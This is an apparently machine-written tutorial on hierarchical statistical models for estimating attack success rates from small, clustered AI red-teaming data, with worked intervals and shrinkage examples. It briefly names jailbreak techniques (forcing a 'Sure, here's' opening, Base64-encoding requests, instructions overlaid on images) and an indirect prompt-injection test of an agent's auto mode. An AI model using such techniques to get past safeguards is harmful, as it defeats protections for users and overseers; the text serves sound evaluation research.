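# Hierarchical statistical models for small, noisy AI red-teaming data

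## What red-team data look like and the terms needed to analyse them

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find behaviour that its developers want to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a poison or leaking a stranger's private data. The attackers may be specialists, members of the public or other AI models. Many studies summarise the outcome as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that a scorer judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. This percentage is often calculated from only a few dozen or a few hundred attempts, which fall into groups because many of them share a technique, a request or an author. Hierarchical models, also called multilevel or mixed-effects models, are used to analyse grouped data like these. Such a model has a separate quantity for each group and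 treats those quantities as draws from a common distribution, which the analyst estimates from the same data.

The term "red teaming" covers very different exercises. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some gave attackers thirty minutes and others two weeks. Some asked for any kind of bad behaviour, while others named one area of risk and listed its subcategories.

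### Searching for failures and measuring how often they occur

Much red teaming is a search for examples and needs no success rate. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe a test at Microsoft of a model that reads both images and text. The model usually refused when the testers typed a request for illegal content, but often complied when they laid the instructions over an image. One working example shows the developer that the weakness exists, and work on a repair can start before anyone knows whether the attack works 30% or 60% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and largely exempt it from their criticism of success rates.

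Generative models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt, so, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, a single harmful response does not show how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to produce another. When the Microsoft team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The resulting frequencies are already measurements, and statistics become important when someone compares two of them or applies one to attacks that nobody has tried.

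### How one row arises

The data from a measuring study form a table with one row per attempt, meaning one submission of one prompt to the system. Each attempt starts from a base prompt, the harmful request behind the attack; Chouldechova and colleagues give the example "Can you guide me to create a phishing website?" The attack alters this text, for example by appending an order to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or by rewriting the request in Base64, an encoding that turns it into an unreadable string of characters. The target system receives the altered prompt and returns a response. A human rater or a judge (an automatic scorer, usually a language model itself) then scores the response, usually as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A careful study also records the attack family (a group of attacks that use the same technique), who or what wrote the attack, which system received it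 and which rater or judge scored the response.

Scoring a response as a success or failure can involve choosing a cut-off. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, a judge model rated each response on a ten-point scale, and the researchers counted scores of six or more as successes. A different cut-off could have given a different success rate from the same responses. The judge's mistakes and disagreements over what should count as a success are separate problems.

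*PersonaTeaming* (2026), a paper on automated red teaming, uses a common definition of attack success rate, successful attacks divided by attempted attacks. From the same rows, it also calculates the share of iterations with at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because researchers actually report the share of goals met, meaning the share of base prompts on which the attack succeeded under the study's own rule. This share equals successes divided by attempts when each base prompt gets one attempt, but the two can differ widely when each gets fifty attempts and one success is enough to meet the goal.

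### Rows that belong together

Rows of red-team data come in clusters, groups of observations that resemble each other because they share something. A plain percentage with a textbook margin of error would be enough if every row came from a fresh prompt, technique and attacker. A model may answer one base prompt under almost any attack and refuse another whatever the wording. A technique that has worked once on a given model is likely to work again. Attackers differ in skill. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, describes red-teaming "challenges" in which individual testers make their own attacks. One gifted tester can therefore supply a large part of the successes. Raters also differ in strictness, and target models in their defences.

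Groupings can be nested or crossed. In a nested design, each lower group belongs to only one higher group, as a town belongs to one county. In a crossed design, every member of one grouping is paired with every member of the other. *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014), which describes a software package for such models, gives each design its own notation. It mentions educational and psychological testing, where every person answers every question, as a typical crossed case.

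The simulations by Feffer and colleagues contain both nested and crossed factors. The researchers derived 45 sets of instructions from five real instruction texts, three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, and an attacking model wrote 100 starting prompts from each set. Each starting prompt belongs to only one set, so prompts are nested within instruction sets. The researchers aimed all 4,500 starting prompts at each of five target models, using an automatic procedure to refine them, so prompts are crossed with target models. The design yields 22,500 rows, of which 20,812 were usable.

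But the data contain only 45 instruction sets for answering questions about instructions, and only five models for questions about target models. Feffer and colleagues fitted a statistical model with varying effects for target model, source text and kind of harm, but none for the starting prompt or the instruction set. A varying effect, also called a random effect, is a group's own deviation from the overall average. The statistical model therefore treats rows that share a prompt as unrelated after adjusting for those three groupings and the measured properties of the instructions, so the very small p-values in the paper deserve some caution.

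Scoring adds its own crossed and nested factors. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulates a language test in which three human raters each score the same 120 texts, so raters and texts are crossed. Three language models also score every text, under four wordings of the scoring instructions and five times per wording. Each set of five runs is nested within one combination of text, model and wording. Runs of a single configuration agreed closely, with a reliability of .91 to .94 where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of a single score was only .74 when Kishore counted differences among models and wordings as error. Because the data are simulated, these figures only illustrate a possibility, but red-teamers face the same risk if they ask one judge the same question five times and treat the agreement as accuracy.

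Ordinary AI evaluations have similar layers. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes repeats of each test item, with items grouped into subdomains and subdomains into domains. It calls a statistical model that ignores these layers "flat" and warns that using one leads to overconfident conclusions.

### Six attack families and one percentage

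In an invented study small enough to check by hand, researchers try six attack families on one target model. For each family, they use 20 different base prompts, with one attempt per prompt.

| Attack family | Different base prompts | Attempts | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 20 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| C | 20 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| D | 20 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| E | 20 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
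| F | 20 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| All | 120 | 120 | 24 | 20% |

Prompts are nested within families here because each prompt appears in only one family. If the researchers had tried the same 20 prompts with all six families, prompts and families would be crossed, and it would be easier to tell a hard prompt from a weak technique. Because they tried each prompt only once, they also can't tell a prompt that always fails from one that fails four times in five.

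The headline figure of 20% means that 24 of these 120 attempts scored as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims like this one from inferential claims, which use the observed number to estimate something wider. Few readers take a published rate as only descriptive. The exact quantity a study is trying to estimate, as distinct from the number it computes, is its estimand.

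For the six families, the estimand could be the success rate of these same techniques on new prompts. It could also be the success rate of techniques in general, with these six as a sample, in which case having only six matters a good deal. A security officer may care about neither rate, since a real attacker would presumably soon drop Family A and use only Family F. The 20% also depends on the researchers' choice to give each family an equal share of the attempts.

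The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), as summarised in NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they also include uncertainty from the selection of questions. The same answers can therefore show a clear difference between two AI models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

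### Priors, posteriors and intervals

Whichever estimand the researchers choose, its value is still uncertain after 120 attempts. Bayesian statistics expresses that uncertainty as probability. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) sets out the steps. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity's possible values before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each of those values. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over those values given the data.

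The posterior for a single proportion takes one line to calculate. Family E, for example, has 5 successes and 15 failures, from attempts assumed to be independent. The Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, *a* and *b*, is a convenient prior because the posterior after *s* successes and *f* failures is also a Beta distribution, with parameters *a* + *s* and *b* + *f*. Beta(1, 1) treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, and Family E's data alone turn it into Beta(6, 16). Its mean is 6/22, or 27%, and its middle 95% runs from 11% to 47%.

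Someone with reason to expect a lower rate might start from Beta(2, 8), which counts about as much as ten earlier attempts with two successes. The posterior would then be Beta(7, 23), with a mean of 7/30, or 23%. With 20 attempts the prior can shift the answer by several percentage points, but with 2,000 attempts at the same observed rate it would hardly matter. Critics object that this makes the result subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the analyst at least has to state the assumption openly, so others can challenge it. They also recommend checking before the analysis whether the prior implies sensible data.

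The range from 11% to 47% is a 95% credible interval, which means that the success rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, given the model, the prior and the data. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would ideally contain the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. Statisticians call the share that actually contain it the procedure's coverage. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that a particular interval contains the rate. For Family E, the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, also runs from 11% to 47%. Such close agreement is common with a flat prior and a single proportion, but less common when the prior is strong.

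### The logit scale and the three kinds of pooling

Statistical models with several groupings rarely add effects to percentages directly, because the result could fall below 0% or rise above 100%. They usually use the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. If *p* is the success rate, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a rate of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25 and a logit of about −1.39. The logit is 0 for a rate of 50% and about 1.39 for 80%. It has no upper or lower limit, so an analyst can add a family's varying effect to the overall average and then convert the sum back into a percentage.

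Effects are harder to interpret on the logit scale. Feffer and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.273 among target models on that scale, and an increase of that size multiplies the odds of success by about 1.31. This raises a success rate of 20% to about 25%, but a rate of 2% only to 2.6%. The estimate also rests on only five models, and it is hard to estimate a spread precisely from so few. In Kishore's simulated example, which has three scoring models, the 95% interval for the corresponding variance runs from 0.020 to 4.136.

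The analyst must still decide how much the estimate for each attack family should draw on data from the others. Gelman and Vehtari (2021), in *What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?*, describe multilevel models as a framework for combining different sources of information, and trace the idea back to Laplace and Gauss. Bob Carpenter's tutorial for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, sets out the options for repeated trials that end in success or failure. Complete pooling treats all groups as identical, which would put Family E at 20% along with the rest. No pooling treats the groups as unrelated and leaves Family E at its own 25%. Partial pooling pulls each group's estimate toward the average by an amount that depends on how much the groups turn out to differ.

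## Why clustered attempts make a percentage look too precise

A plain percentage is a complete-pooling estimate, and its usual margin of error also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In the six-family study, the margin around the overall 20% is about 7 percentage points either way, which is far too small for conclusions about attack techniques in general.

### The usual standard error

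Suppose that every attempt, scored 1 or 0, has the same probability *p* of success. The variance of one score is then *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of successes in *n* attempts has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* to get a rate divides its variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root is the standard error, a measure of how far the observed rate tends to fall from *p*. Nobody knows *p*, so analysts substitute the observed rate *p̂*:

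SE = √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n* )

For the six families, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 120), or 3.7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 12.8% to 27.2%. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which the average of a large number of independent scores approximately follows by the central limit theorem (CLT).

The calculation therefore assumes that the attempts are independent, that there are enough of them for the normal approximation, and that *p̂* is close enough to *p* to stand in for it. It also assumes that the scoring is correct. Differences in difficulty alone don't invalidate the formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. If every attempt used a newly drawn prompt and a newly drawn technique, a hard prompt would be one of the possible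 draws and the formula would hold. The problem arises when several attempts share a prompt or technique.

### Rates near 0% and 100%

The formula can fail even when the attempts are independent. Family A had no successes in 20 attempts, so its standard error is zero and its interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the technique is certain never to work. Family B had one success, and its interval runs from −5% to 15%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the lower end falls below 0% when *p̂* is above zero but below 1/(1 + *n*/*z*²), where *z* is 1.96. With 20 attempts that threshold is 16%, and Families B, C and D are all below it. Similarly, when the success rate is close to 100%, the upper end can exceed 100%.

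The Wilson interval avoids this by not substituting *p̂* for *p* in the variance. It goes through the candidate values of *p* and keeps each one for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that this candidate would imply. The condition is (*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Solving the quadratic gives the two ends:

[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

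With no successes, the interval runs from 0 to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which is 16% for Family A. The Beta posterior with a flat prior gives nearly the same interval.

| Family | Successes in 20 | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Beta posterior, middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0.1% to 16% |
| B | 1 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% | 1% to 24% |
| F | 13 | 44% to 86% | 43% to 82% | 43% to 82% |

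Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these for small evaluations. They prefer both to the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees its stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

When no attempt succeeds, an upper bound on the true rate can also be calculated without software. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the 3/*n* approximation, known as the "rule of three", to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For Family A it gives an upper bound of 15%, against 13.9% from the exact expression. Both bounds are one-sided, so they fall a little below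 the upper end of the Wilson interval. Kaur gives the example of a benchmark of 520 prompts with no harmful responses, which puts the rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

### What sharing does to the variance

All of these intervals still treat the attempts as independent. Suppose instead that *n* attempts fall into clusters of *m* attempts each, and that two scores have correlation *ρ* if they come from the same cluster and are uncorrelated otherwise. Here *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters.

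Let *σ*² be the variance of one score. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. The separate variances come to *nσ*². Each attempt also has *m* − 1 companions in its cluster and a covariance of *ρσ*² with each of them, which adds *n*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*². Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

(*σ*²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

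The part in front of the bracket is the variance for independent attempts. The bracket is the factor known in survey sampling as the design effect and in economics as the Moulton factor (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022, *Cluster-Robust Inference*). Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would give an equally precise average. The effective sample size is *n* when *ρ* is 0 and equals the number of clusters when *ρ* is 1, because every attempt in a cluster then repeats the same information.

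The design effect depends on *ρ* multiplied by *m* − 1, so even a small correlation matters a lot in a large cluster. Kaur calculates that *ρ* = 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 with 10 prompts per cluster and 3.4 with 25.

Measured values of *ρ* vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90 and reduces the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a typical value of 0.74 among school mathematics problems made from the same template, but about 0.03 among programming tasks from the same software repository. Small variations on one jailbreak template are presumably closer to the mathematics problems, although neither study tested attacks.

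Qiu also measured how clustering affects actual scores. One model's score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across repeated draws when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The simple formula predicted a ratio of 2.77 between the two designs, but Qiu measured 3.52 on held-out questions. The 100-template design had drawn a large part of a small pool of templates without replacement, which made it more precise than the formula assumes. Accounting for this raised the predicted ratio to 3.49. The design effect is therefore a decent guide for planning, but how a study picks its prompts can change the size of the effect.

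### The six families again

The six-family data are enough to estimate *ρ*. The success rates of the families have a variance of 0.056 around their average. Multiplying by the 20 attempts per family gives a between-family mean square of 1.12. The corresponding within-family figure is 0.119. The standard estimate from these two is

*ρ* = (1.12 − 0.119) / (1.12 + 19 × 0.119) = 0.295

The design effect is therefore 1 + 19 × 0.295, or 6.6, and the 120 attempts give about as much information as 18 independent ones. The standard error rises from 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points, and the interval widens from 13%–27% to about 2%–38%.

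A cruder method is to ignore the individual attempts and treat the study as six numbers: 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 65%. Their standard deviation is 23.7 points, so the standard error of their average is 23.7/√6, or 9.7 points. With only six numbers, the multiplier should come from Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation. The multiplier is 2.57, which gives an interval from −5% to 45%.

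The interval extends to −5%, which is impossible for a success rate. It is symmetric around 20% because the method assumes roughly normal data, but five of the families have rates of 25% or below and one has a rate of 65%. Converting the rates to logits would normally keep the interval between 0% and 100%, but Family A's rate is zero, which has no finite logit. Using 18 as the number of attempts in the Wilson formula gives an interval of 8% to 43%, which is at least possible. This substitution is only a rough approximation, and Kaur advises against using it in the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose derivation requires a whole number of independent trials.

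The estimate of *ρ* is itself uncertain because it comes from only six families. A textbook interval for it runs from about 0.11 to 0.74, which corresponds to 39 effective attempts at the low end and 8 at the high end.

More attempts on the same families would hardly help. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by *ρ*, or about 20 here, so even a million attempts per family would raise the current effective sample size by only about two. Spreading the same 120 attempts over 24 families, five to each, would raise it to about 55 if *ρ* stayed the same.

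### Clustered standard errors

Clusters in real studies differ in size, and Miller recommends a method of calculating the standard error that allows for this and needs no separate estimate of *ρ*. For each cluster, the method adds up the differences between its scores and the overall average. It then squares each total, sums the squares, divides by *n*² and takes the square root. Differences within a cluster mostly cancel when its scores are unrelated, but add up when they are alike.

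Miller found that, for Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test.

The families in the six-family study averaged four successes each. Their individual counts differed from that average by −4, −3, −2, −1, +1 and +9. The squares of these differences add up to 112, and dividing the square root of 112 by 120 gives a standard error of 8.8 percentage points.

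This estimate is too small because the overall average comes from the same six families and so lies closer to them than the true rate generally does. With *G* equal clusters, the estimated variance is on average (*G* − 1)/*G* times the true variance. MacKinnon and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which multiplies the estimated variance by *G*/(*G* − 1) and takes the multiplier for the standard error from a *t* distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom. For the six families, this reproduces the interval from −5% to 45%. Without the two corrections, the interval would be 3% to 37%.

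The corrections can't supply information that the sample lacks. Family F accounts for 81 of the 112 in the sum of squares. If the researchers had never thought of that family's technique, they would have reported a rate of 11% and a corrected interval of −1% to 23%, half as wide and centred on a much lower rate. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that clustered methods also become unreliable when a few clusters are much larger than the rest. Qiu points out that no method can estimate the variation between clusters from a sample with only one cluster, so the analyst has to take the estimate from earlier data.

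The analyst also has to choose the right clusters. In the six-family data, each base prompt has only one attempt, so clustering by prompt would change nothing and would miss the similarity within families. If prompts and families are crossed, two-way clustering adds the variance from each grouping and subtracts the part counted twice. Human attackers also learn as they go, so their attempts aren't independent. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial.

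Treating attempts as independent can also make a comparison between models look less precise than it is. When two models face the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers both success rates and largely drops out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* applies no design effect to comparisons between models because it would widen the intervals when they should be narrower.

### These prompts, or prompts like them

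How much clustering matters depends on what the researchers want to estimate. If they care only about these six techniques, equally weighted and tried on new prompts, differences among the techniques do not add sampling error. The standard error is then about 3.1 points and the interval is about 14% to 26%, slightly narrower than the usual one. The interval from −5% to 45% applies to techniques in general, and it assumes that the six are a random sample, which a list chosen by researchers rarely is.

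The same distinction applies to prompts, and it determines what repeated attempts can achieve. Let *x* be a prompt's own success probability. Miller splits the variance of an average over *n* prompts, with *K* attempts at each, into two parts:

[ Var(*x*) + E(*x*(1 − *x*))/*K* ] / *n*

The first term is the chance variation in which prompts entered the test, and the second is the chance variation in how the system answered them. Repeating each prompt many times can shrink the second term almost to zero but doesn't change the first. Only the second term matters for a fixed set of prompts, while both matter for the wider population. The table applies this to 100 independently drawn prompts whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an assumption taken from Miller's example.

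| Attempts per prompt | Standard error, these 100 prompts | Standard error, prompts of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 2.9 points |

With one attempt per prompt, the ordinary formula gives an uncertainty of 5.0 percentage points. That is appropriate for estimating the rate across the whole population of prompts, but too large for the rate on the fixed set of prompts tested. NIST makes the same point about benchmark accuracy.

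It isn't always clear which rate a published count describes. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, which reports harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. That gives an exact interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response.

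### No successes in 720 attempts

A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how far apart the two answers can be. In its "auto mode", a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether each action may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, to test this mode against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

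With no successes in 720 runs, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 0.4% if all the runs are independent, but only below about 4% if just the 72 scenarios are. The lower bound is reasonable for these particular scenarios, provided that repeated runs of each are independent. For the wider population of similar scenarios, 4% is safer, because ten runs of one scenario may all fail for the same reason. We can't tell from the data where the right bound lies between the two, because without any successes there is no variation from which to estimate *ρ*, and the clustered standard error is also zero.

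The zero is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. Anthropic reports an average success rate of 0.09% for its latest models with permission checks switched off. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would produce no successes about half the time, and clustering would make zero successes even more likely.

Both bounds also apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to the tested models but not designed around those models' weaknesses. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later targeted attack on auto mode that succeeded.

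That success doesn't contradict the bounds, because an interval describes what would happen if someone drew more attacks from the same population, and an attacker who searches for a weakness draws from a different one. Kaur gives the general argument. Suppose a system fails only on one kind of input, which almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of the inputs in use. A test of any size can then find no failures, even though the system fails almost every time in practice. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how the tested attacks relate to the real ones, which more runs can't provide.

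## How a hierarchical model shares information between groups

Corrections for clustering widen the interval around the overall success rate but don't change the estimates for individual attack families. Family A's estimate is still 0% and Family F's is still 65%, each from only 20 attempts. A hierarchical model estimates the overall rate, the spread among families and each family's rate together, so the results for one family can improve the estimate for another.

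### The beta-binomial model

The simplest hierarchical model for successes and failures has two levels. Each family has its own success rate *θ*, and its number of successes *y* in *n* attempts follows a binomial distribution with that rate. The rates themselves come from a Beta distribution with mean *μ* and concentration *κ*:

*y* ~ Binomial(*n*, *θ*)

*θ* ~ Beta(*κμ*, *κ*(1 − *μ*))

The sign ~ means "is a draw from". The mean *μ* is the average rate in the population of families, and *κ* describes how alike the families are. The larger *κ* is, the more closely their rates cluster around *μ*. *Rgbp*, a paper on software for such models (Tak, Kelly and Morris, 2016), gives the variance of the rates as *μ*(1 − *μ*)/(*κ* + 1).

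The intraclass correlation *ρ* follows from this variance. Two attempts from the same family share one value of *θ*, so the covariance of their scores equals the variance of *θ*. Dividing that covariance by the variance of a single score, *μ*(1 − *μ*), gives *ρ* = 1/(*κ* + 1). The six families had an estimated *ρ* of 0.295, which corresponds to a *κ* of about 2.4.

Once *μ* and *κ* have values, each family's posterior follows from the same rule as for a single proportion. The prior is Beta(*κμ*, *κ*(1 − *μ*)), the data add *y* successes and *n* − *y* failures, and the posterior mean is

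(*y* + *κμ*) / (*n* + *κ*)

The other families therefore count as *κ* extra attempts with a success rate of *μ*. The same formula is a weighted average of the family's own rate, with weight *n*/(*n* + *κ*), and the overall mean, with weight *κ*/(*n* + *κ*). Tak and colleagues call the second weight the shrinkage factor. With 20 attempts and a *κ* of 2.4, this factor is 11%, so every estimate moves about a ninth of the way toward the overall mean of 20%.

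| Family | Successes in 20 | Own rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 2.1% |
| B | 1 | 5% | 6.6% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 11.1% |
| D | 3 | 15% | 15.5% |
| E | 5 | 25% | 24.5% |
| F | 13 | 65% | 60.2% |

The pull is weak because these families differ so much, but it is stronger for a family with little data. Suppose the researchers try a seventh technique twice and it works both times. Its observed success rate is 100%, but the model's estimate is (2 + 0.48)/(2 + 2.4), or 56%. If the technique succeeds in all of its first 20 attempts, the estimate rises to 91%.

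Shrinkage pulls each group's estimate toward the common mean. This deliberately accepts some bias, or error in one direction, in exchange for more precise estimates. *Aspirin*, a worked example that combines six medical studies, describes this tradeoff.

### Why one value of κ is not enough

The calculations so far treat *κ* as known, although its estimate comes from only six families. The interval for *ρ* ran from about 0.11 to 0.74, which corresponds to *κ* from 8.1 down to 0.35. The table keeps *μ* at 20% and changes only *κ*.

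| *κ* | Family A | Family F | New family, 2 successes in 2 | Chance that an untried family succeeds more than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.3% | 64% | 88% | 19% |
| 2.4 | 2.1% | 60% | 56% | 12% |
| 8.1 | 5.8% | 52% | 36% | 3% |

The estimate of *κ* also depends on the estimation method. Maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed counts most probable, gives a *κ* of about 3.8 for the same data.

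Tak and colleagues split the uncertainty about a group's rate into two parts. The first is the ordinary posterior variance for a given *κ* and *μ*, averaged over their plausible values. The second is the variance that arises because the estimate changes with *κ* and *μ*. Plugging in a single pair of values leaves out the second part, so the intervals are too narrow.

The estimate for Family F loses only a little precision because the family has 20 attempts of its own. With *μ* still at 20% and a fairly wide prior for *κ*, the standard deviation rises from about 10 to about 11 percentage points. The loss is much larger for the family with two attempts and for predictions about untried families.

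A full Bayesian analysis gives *μ* and *κ* their own priors and averages over all their plausible values. Adding groups narrows the range of those values, but slowly. Carpenter's tutorial for Stan fits this model to 18 baseball players with 45 turns at bat each, and the 80% interval for *κ* still runs from 25 to more than 200.

### Adding prompts, attackers, raters and target models

The beta-binomial model has room for one grouping, but a red-team study usually has several, often crossed. A logistic model handles them by adding varying effects on the logit scale:

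logit(*p*) = *α* + prompt effect + family effect + attacker effect + rater effect + model effect

Here *p* is the probability that a given attempt scores as a success, and *α* is the logit for an attempt whose effects are all zero. Each kind of effect comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation, which the analyst estimates. The squares of these standard deviations are the variances of the five groupings.

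| Effect | What a large variance means | What the study needs in order to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | Some requests get answers under most attacks, others under almost none | Several attempts per prompt |
| Attack family | Some techniques are much stronger than others | Several families, preferably tried on the same prompts |
| Attacker | Some people or attacking models are more skilled | Several attackers with comparable tasks |
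| Rater | Some raters are stricter than others | Several raters, preferably scoring the same responses |
| Target model | Some systems have better defences | Several systems facing the same attacks |

A standard deviation of 1 among families is large. If a typical family succeeds 20% of the time, families one standard deviation above and below it succeed about 40% and 8% of the time, respectively.

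The six-family study can't support the full model, because one attempt per prompt gives no information about how much prompts differ.

The model also assumes that effects add up. If a technique is strong against one system but useless against another, the analyst needs a further varying effect for each combination of family and target model. The rater effect adjusts for one rater being stricter than the others, but not for a mistake that they all make.

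Effects that a model omits become part of its unexplained variation. In the model that Feffer and colleagues fitted to 20,812 attempts, the measured variables account for about 6% of the variation in attack success, and adding the varying effects raises this to 10%. The remaining 90% combines chance with other differences, including those among individual starting prompts, for which the model has no varying effect.

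### From the fitted model to an average rate

Fitting the model produces thousands of draws from the posterior. Each draw is one set of plausible values for *α*, the standard deviations and every individual effect. To estimate any quantity, the analyst calculates it for each draw, then takes the mean and the middle 95% of the results.

To get an average success rate, the analyst calculates *p* for every relevant combination of prompt, family and target, then takes a weighted average. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a population quantity, which depends on a threat model that specifies a distribution over attacks. Under that view, the weights should come from the threat model, not from the number of attempts each family received.

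Pooling all the trials can give a quite different rate from averaging the groups' rates. In *Implementation of a hierarchical model*, a teaching example, one of six experiments contributes 660 of the 858 trials. The pooled rate is 20%, while the plain average of the six rates is 27%.

The overall average also depends on whether the analyst averages rates or logits. The six partially pooled estimates average 20%, but averaging their logits and converting the result back to a rate gives 14%. The logit scale stretches differences between rates near zero, so Family A's very low rate lowers the average logit more than Family F's high rate raises it.

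For the same reason, converting *α* alone back to a percentage gives the success rate for the median family, not the average rate across families. If the mean logit is −2 and the standard deviation among families is 1.5, the median family succeeds 12% of the time but the average rate is 19%. A paper that reported only the converted *α* would then understate the average rate by more than a third.

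### Differences between models and predictions for new attacks

To compare two target models, the analyst calculates both average rates within each draw, using the same prompts and families, and subtracts one from the other. The subtraction largely cancels effects that the two models share. The differences across draws give an interval for the true difference and the probability that one model is more vulnerable.

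Luettgau and colleagues use a different rule. They treat two models as different if their separate 95% intervals don't overlap, as equivalent if one interval lies inside the other, and as undecided otherwise. Both the overlap test and the equivalence test can mislead. For example, if two independent estimates are 20% and 32%, each with a standard error of 4 points, their intervals overlap, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, running from about 1 to 23 points. Similarly, an interval from 20% to 25% lies inside one from 5% to 60%, but the second is too wide to show that the models are equivalent. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, warn against reading overlap as a sign of no difference and recommend intervals for the differences themselves.

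To predict the result for a new prompt attacked with Family F, the analyst keeps Family F's estimated effect and draws a prompt effect from the distribution of prompt effects. For a new family, the analyst also draws a family effect. Intervals for a new family are wide because they include both the variation among families and the uncertainty about how large that variation is.

In the baseball data, predicting from a single estimate of a player's ability understates the uncertainty. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits in his first 45 at-bats, and the hierarchical model estimated his chance of a hit at 32%. Predicting his hits in the remaining 367 at-bats from that estimate alone gives a standard deviation of 8.9 hits, compared with 21 when the prediction uses the full posterior.

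### Priors when there are few groups

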